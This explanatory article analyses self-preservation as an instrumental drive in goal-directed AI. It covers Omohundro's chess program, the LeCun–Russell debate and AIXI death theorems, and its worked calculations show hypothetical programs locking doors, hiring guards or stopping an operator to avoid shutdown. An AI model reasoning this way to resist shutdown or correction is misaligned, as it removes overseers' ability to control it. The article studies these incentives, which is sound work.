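# Self-preservation as an instrumental drive in goal-directed systems

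## What the claim says and where it comes from

Self-preservation as an instrumental drive is the tendency of a goal-directed system to keep itself running because it can do nothing more for its goal once it stops. The idea belongs to the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) and takes most of its tools from economics. The system doesn't need to be given a wish to survive or to value survival for its own sake. Suppose a program values the total of what it will achieve from now on. If shutdown, meaning the permanent end of its running, would lower that total, the program has a reason to prevent or delay shutdown, and the reason grows with the loss. The standard form of the argument goes back to talks about a chess-playing program that Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at the company Self-Aware Systems, gave in 2007. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced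 it to one conditional: if the goal is good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. He added that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, but that very smart people still disputed it.

Much of the dispute is about when the claim's "if" condition holds. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) states that a capable system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active when doing so helps it complete that goal, but that this does not mean every AI system will protect itself. Whether a given system has this reason depends on facts about that system, and describing those facts requires a few terms.

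### The basic concepts

A goal-directed system, however it is built, chooses its actions by how well their expected results serve a goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, included neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, as long as they take the actions most likely to accomplish their goals. A simple thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it closes a circuit at a set temperature without comparing the results of closing it and leaving it open.

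A utility function is a rule that gives each possible future a number, higher for futures the system prefers. The number attaches to a whole future, so everything that happens later can count towards it. Beliefs are a separate component: the system also assigns probabilities to the futures that might follow each action. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

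EU(action) = sum over all futures of P(future, given the action) × U(future)

A delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. It can deliver 10 for certain by the main road. It can deliver 12 by a short cut, but it believes there is a 0.1 probability that the short cut is blocked, in which case it would deliver none. The short cut's expected utility is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the robot takes it. If the robot instead believed the probability of a blockage was 0.2, the short cut's expected utility would fall to 9.6 and the robot would take the main road, even though its preferences hadn't changed.

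A delivery robot's final goal, the thing it values for its own sake, is to deliver parcels. Keeping its battery charged is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it can't deliver parcels with an empty battery. If it ran on power from an overhead cable instead, it would have no reason to charge the battery. Self-preservation, as the term is used here, is also an instrumental goal.

Engineers who train systems by trial and error use some further terms. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and a system can follow one without calculating anything at the moment of action. A reward function gives a score to each state or step, and the scores then add up over time. Often the later scores count for less: a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a result once for each step of delay, so that the total is

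r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point today. Such a sum is one kind of utility function over futures. The agents in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) maximise the expected value of a sum like this, which directly gives them a reason to protect themselves, since an agent that is off or damaged can add little or nothing to it. The simplest case is the total future achievement of a chess program, with one point for each win and no discounting.

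### The chess program of 2007

Omohundro first stated the argument in full in a talk on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he imagined a chess program whose utility function is "the total number of games it wins in that future". He then identified four general ways any agent of this sort could raise its expected utility, whatever its goal: use its resources more efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and look creatively for new subgoals.

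Most agents' goals go unsatisfied if someone shuts the program off or erases its code, so these agents give that future the lowest possible utility. An agent that picks actions by expected utility will then do almost anything it can to avoid that future. Omohundro stressed that this happens even if the programmer never thought of the possibility.

"Lowest possible" is right for a count of wins, which cannot go below zero, but it is too strong as a general statement. A system that subtracted a point for every lost game could face futures worse than shutdown. By 24 October, in a lecture at Stanford, Omohundro (2007) was saying only that the outcome "will usually have extremely low utility". The weaker wording barely weakens the argument, because the program has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects to do better by running, even if other outcomes would be worse than shutdown.

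Later authors usually cite the written version of the argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which has a longer list of drives. It argues that advanced systems will tend to model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, protect those functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the chess machine has since appeared in the field's standard textbook, where it hypnotises or blackmails its opponents and takes over extra computing power.

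*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restates the argument and takes it furthest. It observes that roboticists like to reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. But the chess robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so if it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it acquires the subgoal of stopping him for good. A utility function that counts only wins gives it no reason not to murder him. This conclusion requires more assumptions than the 2007 argument did. The robot must expect the roboticist to keep trying, have the means to stop him, and value nothing except winning.

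### What a drive is, and where it fails

Omohundro intended an analogy with human drives, but in his 2008 abstract he defined drives more modestly, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". At the Summit he said that an agent does not have to follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, though ignoring the drive has an economic cost. At Stanford he described a pressure that a careful choice of utility function can counteract, so a designer can in principle remove a drive.

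He also limited the survival claim to "most agents" and "virtually any rational economic agent". This allows for exceptions in which shutting down serves an agent's goals, most simply when its final goal is to turn itself off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds a less obvious case, in which two systems share a goal and the less capable one concludes that it should destroy itself and leave control to the more capable one.

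The exceptions Omohundro described in his March 2008 conference talk concern a related drive, to keep one's utility function unchanged. A system that valued the time during which its stored utility function was zero would do best to change that function. A system might also delete parts of a bulky utility function that it never expected to use, to save storage. Or it might add a taste for retaliation and show it to rivals to make its threats credible, a case Omohundro credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Goal preservation can also conflict with self-preservation. In his 2013 text, Omohundro allowed that a defeated system may accept modified goals if the alternative is destruction, since a successor with some of the old goals does more for them than no successor at all.

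### Why expect a system to maximise utility?

All of this assumes a system that behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but many AI programs contain no explicit utility function. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would lead them to behave this way. Pursuing any goal takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Omohundro called anything that uses these up with no benefit, by the system's own standards, a vulnerability. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives from each city to the one it prefers and ends up where it began, having wasted its fuel. Inconsistent attitudes to risk create similar vulnerabilities, since a bookmaker can offer such an agent a series of bets that it will accept but that together lose it money whatever the outcome.

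The mathematics comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and later Leonard Savage, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro recognised that a messy, evolved program need not obey these axioms, but argued that a system that breaks them wastes resources. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to find and remove this waste, including waste that no rival has yet exploited, and the process ends with the system becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

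The philosopher Adam Bales argues against a general version of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He considers four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out cycles like the drive around the Bay. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both options does not reverse a preference. Continuity means that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse. Bales finds that nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity faces a sure loss. At most, it can be shown to pay some fixed price, such as a penny, to escape an arbitrarily small risk. He also doubts that capable systems will remove every vulnerability, because full consistency takes computation that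 might be more useful elsewhere, and a weakness that no one is in a position to exploit does no harm. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in ruthless markets.

Bales's remaining objection, the most important for self-preservation, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can be chosen afterwards. A machine that sits quietly until somebody unplugs it maximises a utility function that rewards sitting quietly. Predicting how an expected-utility maximiser will respond to shutdown therefore requires a premise about what it values. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that pressure towards competence may push systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, and suggests that the kind of goals they have may matter more than the formalism. The survival argument is compatible with this view because it requires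 only a system that foresees the results of its actions and prefers futures with more success to those with less. A system can do both even if some of its other preferences are cyclic.

### How this differs from fear of death

Animals avoid death for a different reason. Ancestors that fled danger left more offspring, and their descendants inherited fear as a motive in its own right. This fear requires no calculation and persists even in an animal with nothing left to accomplish. Natural selection also prepares animals only for situations their ancestors encountered. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. Selection would remove this error only where such bumpers were common.

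The derived motive has no such history and requires no feeling. Its strength depends on what the system still expects to achieve, and it is absent where running adds nothing to the goal. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the objection that Omohundro offers no mechanism by which a machine could acquire drives without the machinery that produces them in living things. He does offer a mechanism, the comparison of expected utilities, but the sceptics have a point because the machine must be capable of making that comparison. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. An ordinary chess engine searches through board positions, none of which includes a power cable, so more computing power will only make it search more positions. Omohundro's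 argument does not apply to such an engine, but it does apply to his robot, whose model of the world contains the robot, the roboticist and the plug.

### The order of the checks

The first question about a particular system is therefore whether it can represent its own shutdown and choose actions that affect it. If it can, the next question is how much it expects to lose, measured as the utility it expects if it keeps running minus the utility it expects if it shuts down now. This loss depends on how the utility function scores the future, and on whether the goal needs this particular system or a copy or successor would serve as well. Even a large loss may not lead to resistance, because the system's response also depends on what else it values and what it believes about the operator who wants to switch it off.

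Those checks assume that someone knows the utility function. If nobody does, the judgement has to rest on how many possible goals favour staying on and which goals the system is likely to have. A designer can instead try to write a utility function that gives the system no incentive to stay on. If the system already exists, an investigator can test whether it avoids shutdown, then vary the conditions to find out why.

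## Calculating what being switched off costs a chess program

The chess program's utility is the number of games it will win. In this made-up example, it wins 6 games a day and its hardware will last another 1,000 days. Its expected number of future wins is 6,000 if it keeps running and zero if someone shuts it down now. The difference, 6,000 wins, is its continuation value, V.

Today an operator may shut the program down for good. The program estimates the probability of this as q = 0.3 if it does nothing. It could instead spend the day protecting itself, say by locking the door of the room that holds the power switch. That would cut the probability to p = 0.05, but the program would play no chess today, giving up c = 6 wins. For simplicity, this example assumes that nobody will threaten the program again after today.

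Do nothing: (1 − q)V = 0.7 × 6,000 = 4,200 expected wins

Lock the door: (1 − p)(V − c) = 0.95 × 5,994 ≈ 5,694 expected wins

The program locks the door and gains about 1,494 expected wins from a day's work. Its utility function has no term for the switch, the operator or survival. The loss c is inside the bracket because it counts only in futures where the program survives. If the operator shuts the program down today despite the lock, it would have lost those 6 games anyway.

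### The price of staying on

The same comparison works for any numbers. Acting is better than doing nothing when (1 − p)(V − c) is greater than (1 − q)V. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and rearranging gives

c < V(q − p)/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the most wins the program would give up for the protection. With the numbers above, that is 6,000 × 0.25/0.95, or about 1,579 wins, which is 263 days of play. The program would have to give up that many wins over later days. For example, it might hire a guard this morning and pay him by renting out its processor for months afterwards. If it had to give up the wins whether or not it survived, the limit would be V(q − p), or 1,500 wins.

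The limit is proportional to V. With 10 days of hardware life left, V is 60 wins and the limit is about 16, so the program still gives up a day to lock the door. With 3 days left, the limit is below 5 wins, and the program plays chess instead.

The size of the threat matters less than how far the action reduces it. If the operator has a spare key, the lock doesn't make shutdown any less likely, so p equals q and the limit is zero however likely shutdown is. But when V is large, a very small reduction is enough to justify the lock. A lock that cut the probability of shutdown only from 0.3 to 0.299 would be worth about 8.6 wins to a program with 1,000 days ahead of it, more than the 6 wins it would give up for the lock.

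### "Lowest possible" and "almost anything"

Omohundro was right that shutdown gives this program "the lowest possible" utility, because a count of wins can't fall below zero. But the program would also end with zero wins if it ran for 1,000 days against opponents it could never beat, or with nobody to play. In either case V is zero, and the program has no reason to give up anything for the lock.

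The program's past wins don't change how much it loses by being switched off. Suppose it has already won 2,000 games and its utility counts its whole career. Shutdown now would leave it with 2,000 wins, and survival would bring it to 8,000. The gap is still 6,000, because the past wins count equally in both outcomes. A champion and a newly installed program with the same prospects therefore have the same reason to stay on. Omohundro called the utility of shutdown "very, very low" in his March 2008 talk, but only its difference from the utility of other futures matters. Adding a million to the utility of every future, including shutdown, would not change the program's choices.

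He also said in 2007 that such an agent will do "almost anything it can" to avoid dying. This is too strong as a general statement, since the program in the example won't give up 1,600 wins, but it is close to true in one situation, when shutdown is certain unless the program acts. Then q is 1 and the limit is V, whatever the value of p. Any chance of a few more wins is better than none, so the program would spend 999 of its 1,000 days on a plan with a one in a hundred chance of working.

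The calculation so far assumes that the shutdown is permanent. Suppose instead that the operator may switch the program off for one day and then restart it. If the hardware will fail on a fixed date, the pause means 6 fewer wins. Putting 6 in place of V in the rule gives a limit of about 1.6 wins, so spending a day on the lock isn't worthwhile. The program's expected total is 5,998.2 wins if it does nothing and 5,994 if it locks the door. If the hardware wears out only while it is running, the pause just postpones the wins, and the program has no reason to resist because it doesn't discount later games.

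That holds only if the program assigns a very low probability, r, to the operator never restarting it. The expected loss from a one-day pause is then 6,000r + 6(1 − r) wins. Locking the door increases the program's expected wins once this loss exceeds 22.8, which happens when r is above about 0.0028.

### What protecting itself would involve

In his 2013 account of the chess robot, Omohundro wrote that a capable system would guard against damage and the loss of its resources as well as against being switched off. It would harden its body and store its data redundantly, with error detection, in several places, because damage is usually confined to one. It would also defend its computers against intrusion and learn to detect deception and manipulation. It might make copies of itself, which would change how a shutdown affects its goal, in ways that depend on what the goal requires.

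Omohundro listed these measures without pricing them. With the price rule, a program can compare them, and the safest is not always the best.

| Measure | Days of play given up | Probability of shutdown | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 4,200 |
| Lock the door | 1 | 0.05 | 5,694 |
| Hire a guard | 10 | 0.01 | 5,881 |
| Move to a fortified site | 100 | 0 | 5,400 |

The program hires the guard, though an animal terrified of death might well choose the fortified site. The site would make the program completely safe and would be better than doing nothing, but it takes 90 more days than the guard and lowers the chance of shutdown by only one more percentage point.

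The robot's plan to stop the roboticist for good depends on expecting him to keep trying. Suppose the operator comes back every morning, each time with a 0.3 probability of shutting the program down. If the program ignores him, it can expect to complete only about 2.3 more days of play, or 14 wins. If it spends each day on a new lock, it never plays at all. To end the threat for good, with a 0.05 chance of failing on the first day, it would give up as many as about 5,985 of 6,000 wins, because repeated attempts make shutdown almost certain.

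A chess program need not use violence to avoid being switched off. If its utility function counts only wins, it would choose between defences by the resources they use and how well they work, and persuading the operator to go away might take fewer resources and work better than attacking him. Some of the defences in Omohundro's 2007 talk were peaceful. He expected such systems to value a social order that protects property rights. He also described "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its store of usable energy in a way that only that system can unscramble. A stronger system that seized the store would get nothing from it, so it would do better to trade.

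### From incentive to behaviour

Omohundro's one-sentence version of the argument from 2016 leaves out how much the program loses by being switched off. It also leaves "good chess" undefined. A program whose goal was a high percentage of wins, rather than a high number, might lose nothing by stopping while its record was high. Most importantly, the conclusion that the machine "should try" to stay on is advice, which a program can follow only if it is built in a certain way.

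The program needs a model of the world that includes its own switch, so it can predict that it will play no games once the power is off. It needs actions that affect the switch, such as moving a robot arm, sending the operator a message or changing a file. It also needs to plan, which means comparing actions by their later results. Locking the door loses 6 wins today but makes up for them over the next three years. A program that considered only today's games would compare 4.2 expected wins from doing nothing with none from locking the door, and would leave the door open. Omohundro assumed all of this in 2007 when he described rational choice as a procedure of specifying goals, identifying the possible actions, following the consequences of each some way into the future, choosing the best, and then updating the model of the world in light of what happens.

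Ordinary chess engines lack these capacities, even though they play better than any human. One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search then refines these estimates by simulating how play might continue, and the program makes the move that the search has visited most often. Because AlphaZero works only on board positions, it has no model of its off switch. It plans very deeply, but it can consider only legal chess moves, and none of them affects the switch.

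AlphaZero's goal is also narrower than the one Omohundro imagined. *Diversifying AI* (2023) gives the reward as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Although AlphaZero played an enormous number of games during training, each search begins at the current position and scores only the game in progress. Similarly, the engine Stockfish ties its evaluation to the chance of winning from the position on the board. An advantage of 1.0 pawn means a 50% probability of a win.

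The program that displays the board switches the engine off by sending it a "quit" command, which, according to python-chess' *UCI engine communication*, ends the engine as soon as possible. Code outside the search handles the command. The engine never compares quitting with continuing, because no branch of its search contains that choice.

Critics of the chess example sometimes take this as a refutation. *Responsible Intelligent Systems*, which makes this argument, also grants that a program whose search space extends beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. It adds that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants is taught chess and then kills its opponent. It objects that assuming the wider search space begs the question. But it has already conceded the conditional claim, so the only question left is the factual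 one of whether people build goal-directed systems whose models and actions reach beyond one game.

A system needs these capacities to work out for itself that it should stay on, but it can behave in a self-protective way without them. A policy shaped by trial and error may protect itself from habit, if avoiding interruption happened to raise its score during training. Suppose a chess program's search uses so much memory that the operating system closes other programs to free some. The program can then search deeper and win more games. Training could strengthen this wasteful style of search, although the program has no representation of the operating system or of the programs it displaced. Protective behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the system calculated V.

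### Whether a survival motive has to evolve

One objection Omohundro said he had met was that the argument "only applies to evolved systems". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the best-known statement of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Natural selection built a survival instinct into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one. They also cited Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for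 dominance, which suggests that the drive to dominate depends more on hormones than on intelligence.

The philosopher Boudry has since added, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, that AI systems do undergo selection, but that it is closer to the domestication of animals. Designers decide which systems to develop further, and they favour friendly and obedient ones. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, for Human Progress, he calls self-preservation "the precondition for everything else" in evolution, where success means surviving and reproducing. A chess program must likewise be running to win any more games, even though it didn't evolve. Domestication is a stronger point, because breeding for obedience might produce systems that value something besides the task. We would then have reason to expect those other values to counteract the drive for self-preservation,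 but the drive would still follow from the goal of winning.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador with an even simpler machine than the chess program. His example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state, choosing an action in each and collecting rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct, a wish for power or any emotion.

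The price rule gives the same result. V is one cup of coffee, and pressing the button reduces the probability of being switched off from q to zero, so the agent would give up at most q cups to press it. Pressing it has no downside, so it is worth pressing for any q above zero. Russell's "however small" depends on this. If pressing the button carried a 1% chance of spilling the coffee, the agent would press it only when q was more than 0.01.

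Zador's main objection questioned whether switching off the human is optimal, since humans may retaliate or build protector robots to stop such attacks. In the chess example, if attacking the operator raised the probability of shutdown from 0.3 to 0.4, the limit would be negative and the program wouldn't attack him even if attacking carried no other penalty. Russell answered that the solution is optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that changing the assumptions doesn't refute the calculation. Zador compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely.

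Each of them was right about his own question. But Zador had also suggested that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could put an impenetrable force field round its off switch, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people are trying to avoid. When violence is dangerous and uses many resources, a system has reason to choose safer methods that use fewer. It loses the incentive to act only when the drawbacks of every available method outweigh the benefits.

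LeCun first replied that the robot's motive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that its owner can then turn it off. He is right, because V is zero after the delivery. The chess program, however, still has 5,994 games to go after winning its 6 today. Russell had earlier said that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, but this is true only for goals that the machine is still needed to achieve.

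The rest of LeCun's case was about design and control. He said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He said designers would include safeguard terms and a way to add new ones, much as car makers fit brakes. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or send a specialised machine to disable it. Russell doubted that designers would get the objective right. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and found out afterwards. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a mistake. They were now disagreeing about how well people correct mistakes, which the coffee robot example can't settle.

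LeCun also said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, citing the lack of dominance behaviour in solitary animals such as orangutans. This doesn't follow for an expected-utility maximiser, because the strength of its motive to stay on depends on how much expected utility it would lose by being switched off. That loss may be equivalent to a fraction of a cup of coffee or to thousands of wins. He also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. In 2019 that was a fair reason to doubt that existing systems had the capacities the argument requires, but it is a weaker one now. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), although sceptical that any AI has goals of its own, describes systems that carry out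 multistep plans by acting on their digital surroundings.

In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop her. Her example is good evidence against "almost anything" but weaker evidence against the price rule, because under that rule one cup of coffee is worth very little effort, and a person also has many other things to lose.

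The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose school roots cognition in the way living things maintain themselves, raises a deeper difficulty. He says a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and on the outside world and that fall apart unless the machine maintains them. Such a machine would put its own existence ahead of its owner's tasks. The article concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be the core goal. That may be true of caring in Di Paolo's sense, but the chess program doesn't care about anything in that sense. It locks the door because doing so gives the higher figure, 5,694 rather than 4,200.

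So LeCun and Zador have good grounds for denying that machines have an animal's fear of death, but Russell's example shows that a machine can protect itself without that fear. The example can't show how many real systems resemble the coffee robot. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains that nobody in the thread recognised the question they should have been debating. He says they should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent will learn to seek it, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about which objective the agent may have.

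## Checking how the utility function scores the future

The chess program that locks its door scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If its designer had written 0 for a win and −1 for a loss instead, a win would still be worth one point more than a loss. The program would choose the same moves in every game, but it would have a reason to bring about its own shutdown.

Say the program plays 10 games a day, winning 6 and losing 4, for its remaining 1,000 days. Under the first scoring, its continuation value V is 6,000, as before. Under the second, running gives an expected −4,000 points and shutdown still gives zero, because a program that is off loses no games, so V is −4,000. If the operator has a 0.3 probability of shutting it down today, doing nothing gives an expected 0.7 × −4,000 = −2,800 points. The program would accept a penalty of nearly 2,800 points to make the shutdown certain.

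### Two definitions of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept consisting of an observation and a reward.

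AIXI predicts its percepts with a semimeasure, a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. If the semimeasure gives one percept a probability of 0.5, another 0.3 and all others zero, then 0.2 is missing. AIXI needs semimeasures for technical reasons, and the missing probability had no agreed meaning for an agent that acts. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying at that step. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent can't act again.

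In the other definition, death is a state the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. That percept includes a reward, and someone has to choose its value.

By Theorem 5 in their paper, the two definitions are equivalent for a value-maximising agent if the reward in the death state is 0. The proof starts with any environment of the first kind and builds one of the second kind by giving the missing probability to a new percept, which has reward 0 and repeats forever once it appears. Both environments give the same rewards with the same probabilities until death, after which the second adds only zeros. Every policy therefore has the same value in both, and the agent behaves identically.

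An agent that merely predicts that its percepts may stop will thus act as if death scored zero, even if no such zero appears in its code. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. The chess program has to predict that its wins would stop, but it needs no concept of shutdown. An investigator who finds no such concept inside a system therefore hasn't ruled out a motive for avoiding shutdown.

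The two theorems about behaviour concern an agent that knows its environment and always has some action with a non-zero value. An action that is certain to kill the agent has a value of zero, since no rewards follow it. If rewards are never negative, the action with a non-zero value must have a positive value, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

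Both theorems cover only certain, immediate death. The price rule extends them to risks such as the operator's 0.3. Theorem 8 also requires every reward to be below zero, but the chess program scores 0 for a win. A program that scored 0 for a win and −1 for a loss would be indifferent to shutdown if it were sure of winning all its remaining games, but would prefer shutdown if it expected to lose even one.

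AlphaZero's scoring, which subtracts a point for a loss, falls under neither theorem. If a program added up those scores over its whole future, the sign of V would depend on its opponents. With 6 wins and 4 losses a day, it gains 2 points a day, so V is 2,000. Against stronger opponents, with 4 wins and 6 losses a day, V is −2,000. The program would then have a reason to seek shutdown rather than resist it, even though its utility function hadn't changed.

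### Why adding a constant matters

Subtracting one point from every game changes the program's choices because the number of games depends on what the program does, whereas adding a constant to every future, including shutdown, would not change them. The 0 and −1 scoring is the 1 and 0 scoring with one point subtracted from each game. Over 10,000 games, this lowers the value of running from 6,000 to −4,000, but it does not change the value of shutdown, which contains no games.

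The designer can restore the original incentive by shifting the score for shutdown as well. If the program also loses a point for each game it misses while off, shutdown scores −10,000 and running still scores −4,000, so V is 6,000 again. Martin and colleagues explain that the reward for death stays at zero unless the designer adds a death state to the model and sets its reward explicitly. With a reward of zero, death is the worst outcome for the agent when its other rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best when those rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0.

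A delivery robot that loses a point for every minute until its parcel arrives raises the same problem. If the robot stops losing points when it shuts down, immediate shutdown scores 0, which is higher than the score for any delivery that takes time. If it keeps losing points until somebody delivers the parcel, and it can deliver the parcel soonest, it has a reason to stay on. Someone judging the robot needs to know how its utility function scores the time after shutdown, which the list of rewards it can receive while running may not include.

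Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

### When survival makes the danger look smaller

Unlike the agent in Theorems 7 and 8, AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving distorts what it learns. Suppose the chess program starts with two equally probable hypotheses, the first that the operator has a 30% chance of shutting it down each morning and the second that he never will. If it survives ten mornings, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 2.7%. It then estimates the chance of shutdown on the next morning at about 0.8%, even if the true figure is still 30%.

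Martin and colleagues proved that while AIXI is alive, its belief in a risky environment can never rise relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment. Only its death would be evidence for the risky one, and it can't learn from that. Its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the real risk. It can still believe that other actions are deadly, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff, for example, gets no misleading evidence that jumping is safe.

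A system can therefore have a large positive V and still take no precautions, because it underestimates the threat. The result depends on the agent having no evidence about the threat except its own survival. A chess program that saw the operator shut down the machine next to it could correct its estimate.

### Totals and averages

Omohundro's example used a total, but people often judge chess players by the percentage of games they win. Suppose the program has won 1,200 of its 2,000 games, or 60%, and its expected win rate over the next 10,000 is also 60%. Its expected overall percentage is 60% whether it plays them or not, so V is zero.

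Past wins affect V when the utility function scores the percentage of games won, but not when it scores the total. If the program has been lucky and won 70% of its first 2,000 games, playing another 10,000 at its usual 60% rate will lower its record to about 61.7%. It would rather shut down than play them, although refusing to play would protect its record just as well. If it has been unlucky and won only 50%, playing on will raise its record to about 58.3%, so it has a reason to keep running.

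Even a program whose record matches its ability gains something by running if it can choose when to stop. Suppose a program that wins 60% of its games on average has won 3 of its first 5 and plays another. If it wins, its record is 67%, and it plays no more. If it loses, it plays thousands more, and its record returns to about 60%. On average it ends with 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 60% = 64%, which is better than the 60% it would keep by shutting down after 5 games. The advantage shrinks as the number of games grows. After 1,200 wins in 2,000 games, one more win adds only 0.02 of a percentage point.

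An average per calendar day gives the program a reason to avoid shutdown. Over the next 1,000 days, the program expects to average 6 wins a day if it runs and none if it shuts down now, because the days count either way. Dividing the total by a fixed 1,000 doesn't change how any of the options compare, so the program will pay for the same locks and guards as it would to maximize total wins. An average per day of running time counts only the days before shutdown, so, like the win percentage, it gives a program with a steady rate of 6 wins a day no reason to continue.

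### Discounting and the horizon

So far a win three years away has counted as much as a win today. With a daily discount factor γ, the program's continuation value is

6 + 6γ + 6γ² + 6γ³ + … = 6/(1 − γ)

The formula assumes the hardware lasts forever, but even with γ = 0.99, wins after day 1,000 add almost nothing. The table applies the price rule to the same locked door as before. The first row shows the original program, which has no discounting and 1,000 days to run.

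| Daily discount factor | Continuation value | Most it would give up for the lock | Expected value of doing nothing | Expected value of locking the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1,579 | 4,200 | 5,694 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 158 | 420 | 564.3 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 15.8 | 42 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 5.7 |

At 0.5 the lock no longer pays. The program changes its choice at a discount factor of about 0.74, where V is 22.8.

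Discounting weakens the chess result but can't reverse it, because a smaller positive V is still positive. Even at 0.5, the program would lock the door if shutdown were otherwise certain, since 5.7 is better than zero. A program that discounts steeply would also readily accept protection in exchange for a later sacrifice. Giving up 6 wins three days from now in exchange for a guard would count as a loss of only 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 of a win today, well below the limit of 3.2.

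It also has less reason to act early. If γ = 0.9 and the threat is ten days away, with the same probabilities, the wins that would follow are worth only about 21 today. Fitting a lock now would gain about 5.2 wins and give up 6, so the program leaves the door open and plays chess, but on the day of the threat the same lock is worth fitting. An operator who announced the shutdown ten days ahead and saw no reaction would learn little about what the program would do on the day.

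Interpreting a discount factor requires knowing the length of a time step. At 0.99 per day, an outcome about 69 days away counts half as much as an immediate one. If the same factor applies per second, the value halves in about 69 seconds, and outcomes an hour away count for almost nothing.

The calculation also depends on how much the program can achieve later. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro joked that a chess machine would want to build a spaceship to reach resources it can use in space, "especially if their time horizon is very long". Growth partly offsets discounting. If the program can raise its daily wins by half a percent every day, its continuation value at γ = 0.99 over 1,000 days is about 1,180 rather than 600.

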